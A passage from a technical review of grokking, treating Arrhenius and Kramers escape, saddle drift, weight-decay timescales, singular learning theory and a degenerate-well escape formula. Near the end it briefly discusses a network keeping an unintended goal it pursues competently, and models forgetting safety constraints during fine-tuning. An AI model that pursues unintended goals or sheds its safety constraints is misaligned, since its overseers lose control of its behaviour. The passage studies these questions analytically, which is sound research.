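The fitted barrier of 0.15 is still about five times the recalculated one. Ersoy and Wiesner attribute the excess to the curvatures in the network's 170 dimensions. But in the Eyring–Kramers formula, curvature affects only the prefactor. Their correction is proportional to temperature, so dividing it by temperature gives a constant that shifts the line in an Arrhenius plot up or down without changing its slope, which gives the barrier. The temperature scale is a more likely source of error. Ersoy and Wiesner estimated it from the trace of the gradient covariance, which adds up the noise in every direction, but crossing a barrier depends on the noise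 along the escape route.

Theory also suggests that escape should go the other way. Wang and Jacot (2023), in *Implicit bias of SGD in L2-regularized linear DNNs*, proved that SGD can jump from a solution with more features to one with fewer, but has zero probability of jumping back. The gradient for one layer is multiplied by the weights of the other layers, so when a feature's weights are close to zero, the data gradient and the minibatch noise acting on them are both small, and weight decay shrinks them further toward zero. Wang and Jacot conclude that the Langevin approximation is inadequate for these networks. Their proof covers filling in the missing entries of a matrix, with small weight decay and a small learning rate, so it doesn't rule out the escapes that Ersoy and Wiesner saw, but it does make minibatch noise of constant strength a poor explanation for them.

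The run on 25 examples probably had no minibatch noise, because its batch size was 64. Its barrier was also tiny. For small β the barrier height is about β³/(2c²), or roughly 10⁻⁸ here, and the saddle is at w ≈ β/c ≈ 0.003. If each layer still had a weight of 0.01 for the missing feature, the network would already be past the saddle. Gradient descent would then take about 1,400 epochs to make the feature visible, which is close to the observed delay.

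### Grokking without minibatch noise

Training on the full batch from the start is a direct test of whether grokking needs minibatch noise.

Kumar and Sankaranarayanan (2026), in *Flat Loss, Evolving Features*, trained a network with one hidden layer on addition modulo 31. They chose to examine steps 4,500 to 12,000 before running 20 networks. In every run, training accuracy stayed at 100 per cent throughout that period and the training loss varied by less than 8 per cent, while test accuracy rose from zero to above 90 per cent. The network's internal features changed throughout the period. A new output layer, fitted to these features using only the training examples, reached 90 per cent test accuracy more than 3,000 steps before the network itself did.

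Other studies support this. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) reports grokking in a deeper network on the same task, trained full batch with the Adam optimiser. It counts a run as grokking only if test accuracy passes 95 per cent at least 500 epochs after training accuracy reaches 100 per cent. In *Grokking modular arithmetic* (2023), Gromov found generalising solutions with plain gradient descent.

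Grokking on modular arithmetic therefore doesn't require minibatch noise, although noise could still change the length of the plateau or cause delays in other tasks. Full-batch training can also leave a basin if its steps are too large. Kumar and Sankaranarayanan used steps of fixed length, no matter how small the gradient was. Gromov describes an earlier proposal that the training loss must suddenly explode before Adam can grok without regularisation. Such jumps are not thermal escape, and their timing would not follow the Arrhenius law.

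### Slow drift instead of waiting

A plateau can also come from slow drift away from a saddle, which Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli worked out for deep linear networks in 2013. Let u be the strength with which a two-layer network reproduces a feature of strength c. Without noise or weight decay, and with equal weights in the two layers,

du/dt = 2u(c − u).

Growth is proportional to u, so a feature that starts close to zero stays there for a long time. Starting from u₀, it reaches half its final strength after

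t = (1/2c) · ln(c/u₀ − 1).

With c = 1, this takes 6.9 time units from u₀ = 10⁻⁶ and 13.8 from u₀ = 10⁻¹². The rise from 10 to 90 per cent takes 2.2 units in both cases. At a learning rate of 0.001, the network that starts at u₀ = 10⁻⁶ spends several thousand steps on a plateau and then learns the feature in about 2,200 steps.

Noise shortens such a plateau by pushing the network off the saddle, but the effect is weak. If the surface falls away from the saddle with curvature κ, the time to leave grows like ln(1/ε)/(2κ) as the temperature ε falls. Halving the temperature adds only about 0.35/κ to that time, whereas it would multiply the time to cross a barrier.

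The plateau in this example occurs before the network has fitted its training data, so it is not yet grokking. *Feature Lottery?* (2026) applies the same idea to the later plateau. In its account, a network trained on modular arithmetic becomes able to generalise within about 40 steps and then spends thousands of steps leaving a saddle. The paper calls this plateau metastable, but a saddle is unstable to small disturbances, so it is not metastable in Kramers' sense. In the three runs without weight decay, test accuracy stayed near 1 per cent.

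Noise could also make a fitted network diffuse slowly along a connected set of solutions with near-zero loss. With squared loss, however, minibatch sampling produces no noise once the network fits the training data exactly, so the noise would have to come from another source.

Weight decay can move the network along the same set without noise, and the evidence for this account is better. Lyu, Jin and colleagues (2023) proved in *Dichotomy of Early and Late Phase Implicit Biases Can Provably Induce Grokking* that grokking occurs in several settings with large starting weights and small weight decay. The network first finds a solution that fits the training data but generalises badly. Weight decay then shrinks the weights until the network reaches a solution that generalises. Weights that start at scale α and shrink at rate β reach a scale of about 1 after roughly (1/β) · ln α. With α = 100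 and β = 0.01, that is about 460 time units. Boursier, Pesme and Dragomir (2025) describe the same two stages for general training losses in *A Theoretical Framework for Grokking*. The network fits the data quickly, then its weights shrink slowly.

Taeyoung Kim (2026), in *Grokking on the Weight-Decay Clock*, identified which part of this slow motion matters. Some changes to the parameters leave every training prediction the same but alter predictions on new inputs. In those directions only weight decay acts, and in a linear model it shrinks the leftover component by a fixed fraction at each step. With learning rate η and momentum μ, the delay is about

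(1 − μ)/(ηβ) · ln(starting size / final size) steps.

In a modular addition experiment, the measured delay was almost exactly proportional to (1 − μ)/(ηβ), with a slope of 1.01 on logarithmic axes. A barrier would instead give a delay that depends exponentially on 1/η. Kim's theory does not cover grokking without weight decay or explain why test accuracy jumps so abruptly.

Smooth motion can still produce a sudden improvement, because accuracy changes only when a prediction flips from wrong to right. Žunkovič and Ilievski (2024), in *Grokking phase transitions in learning local rules with gradient descent*, show this with a classifier whose only parameter is a threshold between two groups of points. Gradient descent moves the threshold smoothly towards the gap between the groups. Training error reaches zero when the threshold passes the last training point on its side, and test error reaches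 zero later, when the threshold enters the gap. If the last training point is ten times as far from the threshold's final position as the edge of the gap is, the delay is ln 10 ≈ 2.3 time units.

Measurements inside networks also support gradual change. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), Nanda, Chan and colleagues worked out the algorithm that a small transformer uses for modular addition and tracked how much of it the network had learned during training. The network made continuous progress towards the algorithm before test accuracy jumped. Weaker weight decay made grokking much slower, and without any regularisation their networks did not grok on this task.

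### First-order transition or glass?

Physicists also disagree about whether grokking is a first-order phase transition, like water turning to vapour, in which two distinct states coexist. Rubin, Seroussi and Ringel (2023), in *Grokking as a First Order Phase Transition in Two Layer Networks*, argue that it is. They analysed two-layer networks trained to equilibrium with Langevin dynamics and calculated the distribution of each neuron's weights. With little data, all neurons fluctuate around a state that does not match the pattern to be learned. Past a critical point, neurons that match the pattern coexist with neurons that still do not.

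This result describes equilibrium as the amount of data, the noise or the network's width varies, and it does not give a waiting time. Coexisting states could trap a network for a long time, but Rubin and colleagues did not measure an escape. Their formulas rely on an approximation that removes the gap between training and test performance, although they report the same changes in the neurons with finite data sets, where the gap is present.

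Zhang and colleagues looked for a barrier in one-layer transformers and did not find one. They estimated how much of parameter space corresponds to each combination of training loss and test accuracy. The logarithm of this volume is the entropy, and an entropy barrier would be a scarcity of networks between memorising and generalising. On the two tasks where the transformer grokked, they found neither this scarcity nor a barrier in the training loss. They compare grokking to the slow relaxation of a glass. Training lowers the loss so fast that the network gets stuck far from equilibrium, where tiny gradients slow further progress. When they held the overall size of the weights fixed, grokking largely disappeared and the network stayed close to equilibrium throughout.

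Their measurement is good evidence against a bottleneck in test accuracy, but it cannot rule out all barriers, because it groups together networks with the same loss and accuracy that may be far apart in parameter space and separated by regions of higher loss. Glassy behaviour doesn't rule out barrier crossing either, since a glass can relax through many small escapes. Gunn Kim's *Non-Equilibrium Stochastic Dynamics as a Unified Framework for Insight and Repetitive Learning* uses barrier crossing to represent sudden insight in a toy model, where a brief spike in temperature carries a particle over a barrier. The model contains no neural network, and its spikes are imposed externally on a fixed schedule, whereas grokking can occur with no change in the training settings.

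Bi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Grokking as a Falsifiable Finite-Size Transition*, tested the claim that grokking is a phase transition by training transformers on modular addition and treating the prime p as the system size. They trained 50 transformers at each setting, with primes up to 397 and varying shares of the possible pairs as training data. Near the critical share, the differences between runs kept growing with p instead of levelling off, which favours a phase transition over a smooth change. Whether the transition is first-order remains open. One statistic suggested that it is for the two largest primes, but the runs did not split into two groups, as they would if two states coexisted. The study compared networks at the end of training, so even a clear first-order result would not show how long a network takes to generalise.

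## What does singular learning theory add about stages of training?

Singular learning theory describes which solutions carry the most weight in a Bayesian analysis of a given amount of data, but not how long training takes to reach them. Researchers have used the theory to divide training runs into stages, but this division alone does not show that a network crossed a barrier between stages. The theory's clearest contribution to the escape problem is a number, λ, that measures how degenerate a well is. In the formula that Wang and Zhu proved in November 2026, λ plays the role that curvature does for an ordinary well.

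### Measuring degeneracy by volume

A statistical model is singular, roughly speaking, when different parameters can produce exactly the same predictions. Neural networks are singular. For example, a ReLU unit passes on a positive input unchanged and outputs zero otherwise, so doubling its incoming weights and halving its outgoing weights leaves the network's predictions the same. The best solutions therefore form curves or surfaces instead of isolated points. The loss has no curvature along them, so the ordinary Eyring–Kramers formula does not apply.

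The Japanese mathematician Sumio Watanabe developed singular learning theory for such models. Its central quantity, the local learning coefficient λ, comes from counting the parameters near a solution that are almost as good. Let V(δ) be the volume of nearby parameters whose loss is within δ of the minimum. As δ shrinks,

V(δ) ≈ a · δ^λ,

where a is a constant. For L = w², the condition w² < δ gives an interval of length 2√δ, so λ = 1/2. For the flatter L = w⁴, λ = 1/4. A completely flat direction adds nothing to λ. A well with ordinary curvature in all d directions therefore has λ = d/2, and a degenerate well has a lower value.

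Where sets of solutions cross, V(δ) can also contain a factor (log(1/δ))^(m−1), with m a whole number called the multiplicity. For example, the solutions of L = x²y² are the two coordinate axes, and the volume inside a square around the origin shrinks like √δ · log(1/δ).

### Which solution wins as data grow

In Bayesian learning, each parameter setting w has a weight proportional to its prior probability times exp(−nL(w)), where n is the number of training examples and L is the average negative log-likelihood. Within a region, parameters whose loss exceeds the minimum by much more than 1/n contribute little. The rest occupy a volume of about n^(−λ), so the region's total weight is about exp(−nL) · n^(−λ), with L now the loss at the bottom. The free energy is minus the logarithm of this weight:

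F ≈ nL + λ log n.

The region with the lowest free energy has the most posterior weight. Since nL grows faster than log n, a degenerate solution with a higher loss can have the lowest free energy when data are scarce, but a solution with a lower loss can replace it as n grows.

Suppose a new solution has a loss 0.01 lower than the old one and a λ that is 2 higher. Their free energies are equal when 0.01n = 2 log n, at about n = 1,460. Leaving out constants, the odds are about 45 to 1 in favour of the old solution at n = 1,000 and about 120 to 1 in favour of the new one at n = 2,000.

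This calculation does not include training time, and n stays fixed during a run on a fixed data set. One can add time by sampling from the posterior with Langevin dynamics, which spends time in each place in proportion to exp(−L/ε). With a uniform prior, this matches the posterior if the temperature ε is 1/n, so more data means a lower temperature. If the loss at the pass between the two solutions is 0.02 higher than at the old solution, going from 1,460 to 2,000 examples multiplies the exponential factor in the waiting time by about 50,000. The extra data therefore favour the new solution but also make it much harder to reach. In SGD, the temperature depends mainly on learning rate and batch size, so this link between data and waiting time need not hold.

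### Polygons in a toy model

The toy model of superposition, which Elhage and colleagues introduced in 2022, is small enough for a direct comparison of the Bayesian account with SGD. *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition* (Chen, Lau and colleagues, 2023) studies a version in which the network compresses six inputs into two hidden units and is trained to reconstruct them. Only one input is non-zero at a time. Each input has a weight vector in the plane, and at many of the model's critical points, where the gradient is zero, the vectors form a regular polygon.

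A pentagon represents five of the inputs and has a loss of 0.0687 and λ = 7. A hexagon represents all six and has a loss of 0.0482 and λ = 8.5. The hexagon's λ is 1.5 higher because three parameters (two weights and a bias) can vary freely in the pentagon but not in the hexagon, and each adds one half.

The formula nL + λ log n predicts a change from pentagon to hexagon at about 445 examples. Chen and colleagues included the constant terms, which raised the prediction by a third, to about 600. This agrees well with their samples from the posterior, where the change occurred between 600 and 700.

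They then trained the model with SGD on 1,000 examples. The loss plateaued at the values of known critical points, and the estimated λ rose when the loss dropped to a lower plateau. SGD and the posterior therefore share critical points, but they don't share all transitions. No SGD run went from the pentagon to the hexagon, although the hexagon has more posterior weight at 1,000 examples. Chen and colleagues note that a high barrier or a large distance between two regions could make such a transition very rare.

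They conjecture that, conversely, every transition seen in training has a Bayesian counterpart. Their analysis supported this for most transitions they observed and was inconclusive for two. Even if the conjecture is right, it only covers which transitions can happen, not how long they take. The plateaus also don't show whether SGD was trapped in a well or slowly leaving a saddle. Deep linear networks plateau near saddles even though there is no barrier to cross.

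### Stages in transformers

Larger networks have no such catalogue of critical points, so Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, tracked λ instead. At each saved checkpoint, they ran a Langevin sampler kept near the current parameters and measured the average rise in loss. Near a minimum, this rise is λ times the temperature. They placed stage boundaries where the λ curve levelled off.

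In a language model with about 3 million parameters, most of these stages matched changes in what the model could do. In the first 900 steps it learned which token tends to follow which, and by step 6,500 it had learned common longer phrases. Between steps 6,500 and 17,000 it formed an induction circuit, a set of attention heads that lets a model continue a pattern from earlier in the text. No significant change in what it could do was found in the last stage.

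A second transformer, with about 50,000 parameters, had to infer a linear rule from examples in its input. It ignored the examples for the first 1,000 steps and learned to use them over the next 39,000. It then got worse on unusually large inputs while still improving on typical ones.

λ fell during part of both runs, including the long period in which the second transformer became worse at handling large inputs. The Bayesian transitions described above go the other way, to a lower loss and a higher λ. A fall in λ at constant loss would also reduce the free energy, but Hoogland and colleagues call a full explanation of these stages an open problem.

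They did not test the stages for the signatures of Kramers escape, and some of their results count against a simple wait in a well. The attention heads that later formed the induction circuit began to work together before step 6,500 and before any measurable change in the model's outputs or attention patterns, whereas a particle waiting in a well makes no such progress. Runs with different random seeds also went through similar stages. Those stages need not have begun at the same step, but if the boundaries were Kramers escapes, their timing should vary widely from seed to seed.

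### Free-energy differences and waiting times

Lakkapragada (2025), in *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions*, tested the hypothesis that the time from memorising to generalising grows exponentially with the drop in free energy between the two states. Lakkapragada trained 500 networks on addition modulo 53, using 40 per cent of the possible pairs. For the 168 networks that grokked, a straight line fitted to the logarithm of the delay against the free-energy difference had a negative slope and a low R².

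The paper calls this slope consistent with the hypothesis, but its signs conflict. It defines the difference as the free energy before grokking minus the free energy after, which is positive if grokking lowers the free energy, but then states that the difference is negative. The formula as written predicts a rising line, so a falling line would contradict it. If the plotted difference is instead "after minus before", a falling line means that larger drops took longer, which fits the hypothesis. Leaving out the 332 runs that did not grok could also distort the relationship, because some of them may have needed more time.

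The second test used 60 toy models of superposition and gave a line with the opposite slope. The slope's direction depended on the method for detecting transitions, and Lakkapragada judged the test inconclusive.

Better data would not fix the main problem, which is that an Arrhenius rate depends on the barrier between two states and not on the difference between the states themselves. For Langevin dynamics, that difference does fix the ratio of the two waiting times:

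T(old → new) / T(new → old) = exp(F_new − F_old).

If the new state's free energy is 5 lower, returning to the old state takes about 150 times as long as leaving it. Leaving could still take a hundred steps or a billion, depending on the barrier between the states. Lakkapragada lists estimating this barrier as future work.

### Escape from a degenerate well

Wang and Zhu's formula includes the barrier. Their proof, like that of the ordinary formula, divides the equilibrium weight of the well by the capacity of the pass.

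At temperature ε, a particle spends most of its time where the loss is within about ε of the minimum. That region has a volume of about ε^λ, so the weight of the well is

aΓ(λ + 1) · ε^λ · (log 1/ε)^(m−1),

where Γ is the gamma function, which extends the factorial to fractions. The capacity of an ordinary saddle in d dimensions is proportional to ε^(d/2) · exp(−h/ε), where h is the barrier height. Dividing the weight by the capacity gives

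T ≈ C · ε^(λ − d/2) · (log 1/ε)^(m−1) · exp(h/ε).

The exponential is the Arrhenius law, unchanged. The power of ε compares the room in the well with the width of the pass. The logarithm appears only when m is greater than 1. The constant is

C = aΓ(λ + 1) · √|det H(s)| / [μ(2π)^(d/2 − 1)],

where H(s) is the Hessian at the saddle and −μ is its one negative eigenvalue. If the well is an ordinary quadratic one, then λ = d/2 and m = 1, and the result is the standard Eyring–Kramers formula.

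When d = 10, an ordinary well has λ = 5. If a degenerate well has λ = 2 and the same barrier, then at ε = 0.01 the power of ε lengthens the stay by a factor of 0.01^(−3), or one million. The constants can change this factor considerably. For example, the degenerate well might have curvature 1 in four directions and be flat over a length of 1 in the other six, while the ordinary well has curvature 1 in all ten. The ordinary well's effective width in each direction is √(2πε) ≈ 0.25, so the degenerate well is about four times as wide in six directions, and the particle stays about 4,000 times as long. If the flat directions have length 2, the factor is about 260,000.

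Degeneracy also biases measurements of a barrier. The local slope of an Arrhenius plot becomes h + (d/2 − λ)ε instead of h. In the example, this adds 0.03 to the estimate, so a true barrier of 0.05 would be measured as 0.08.

The theorem requires uniform Gaussian noise, a temperature that goes to zero, and a loss that is real-analytic on a periodic parameter space. Analytic functions are smooth, which rules out ReLU networks. The theorem also requires exactly two separate sets of optimal parameters, both with zero loss, and every lowest route between them must go through a single non-degenerate saddle.

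That last condition is hard to meet in a neural network, because symmetries that make wells degenerate usually act on saddles too. In the toy model of superposition, rotating all the weight vectors together leaves the loss unchanged, so a saddle also belongs to a circle of equivalent points. When a well and a saddle share a flat direction, its effects on the well's statistical weight and the saddle's capacity should largely cancel. Comparing λ with d/2 would then overstate how long the network stays in the well.

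Wang and Zhu's safety concern is that a network may keep a learned behaviour, such as competently pursuing an unintended goal. If that behaviour and the intended one occupy separate wells, the formula gives the average time before continued noisy training moves the network from one to the other. Applying it this way first requires showing that networks in the two wells behave differently, since different sets of parameters can represent the same function. The average also does not give the probability that the change happens within a fixed training budget.

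*Learning Theory*, a research agenda from the British government's AI Security Institute, asks how quickly models forget safety constraints during continued fine-tuning and whether theory can put an upper bound on the rate. Wang and Zhu's formula cannot give this rate directly, because fine-tuning on new data changes the loss surface. The old well may move or disappear, and then the network can leave without crossing a barrier.

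### Drift without a barrier

A network can also change while staying within one connected set of zero-loss solutions. In *Langevin dynamics along the zero set of real-analytic potentials*, Larsson (2026) found that a particle moving along such a set under Langevin noise is pulled strongly towards more degenerate points.

One of Larsson's examples, with specific exponents, is L = x⁴y². The loss is zero on both axes, with λ = 1/2 on the x-axis and λ = 1/4 on the y-axis. The valley along the x-axis has a width proportional to √ε/x², so it widens towards the origin. Random kicks carry a particle in this valley towards the wider part more often than away from it, which produces an average drift of −2ε/x. This drift becomes stronger as the particle approaches the origin, where it moves onto the more degenerate y-axis and stays there.

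From x = 1, this drift takes about 1/(2ε) time units on average, or 50 at ε = 0.01 and 500 at ε = 0.001. Crossing a barrier of 0.05 would take e⁴⁵ times as long at the lower temperature, ignoring the prefactor. Such drift lowers λ without raising the loss, so it might explain the stages in which Hoogland and colleagues saw λ fall. Nobody has shown that it caused them, and the loss was still changing in those runs.

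Larsson derived a candidate for the limiting motion but did not prove that the particle's path converges to it. The analysis also assumes uniform noise, so it applies more naturally to SGD with added noise than to plain SGD, whose minibatch noise can vanish at zero loss.

### Slower than ordinary diffusion

Brownian motion on flat ground covers a distance proportional to the square root of time. Hennick and De Baerdemacker (2025), in *Almost Bayesian*, report that network weights move more slowly than this late in training. They model SGD as diffusion through a porous material, in which dead ends and narrow passages slow the spread. In their theory the distance travelled grows as

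t^(d_s / 2λ),

where d_s, the spectral dimension, describes how much of the available space the process reaches. For a small language model they estimated λ = 32 and d_s = 21.4, which gives an exponent of 0.33. Doubling the distance then takes about eight times as long, compared with four times for Brownian motion.

The power law fitted the measured distances well, but this is weak evidence that λ controls the motion. Hennick and De Baerdemacker calculated d_s from the measured exponent and λ, so the formula would match that exponent for any value of λ. Their prediction that d_s should not exceed λ amounts to predicting that the exponent is at most one half, which means that the weights move no faster than Brownian motion.

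They also compared where SGD runs ended with samples from an approximate Bayesian posterior on a small classification task. The two distributions differed at first but nearly matched after a correction for how easily SGD can reach each region. The correction includes a length scale that they chose by comparing the theoretical distribution with the observed one.

If this model is right, late SGD has memory, meaning that its current rate of change depends on the whole earlier path. Waiting times would then not follow the exponential distribution that Kramers' theory predicts. But a particle trapped in an ordinary well would also appear to diffuse slowly, because it stops getting further from its starting point. In three image networks the fitted exponent was 0.004 or less, so the weights had almost stopped moving away from their starting point. Their distance from that point cannot show whether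 a porous landscape or a simple well was holding them.
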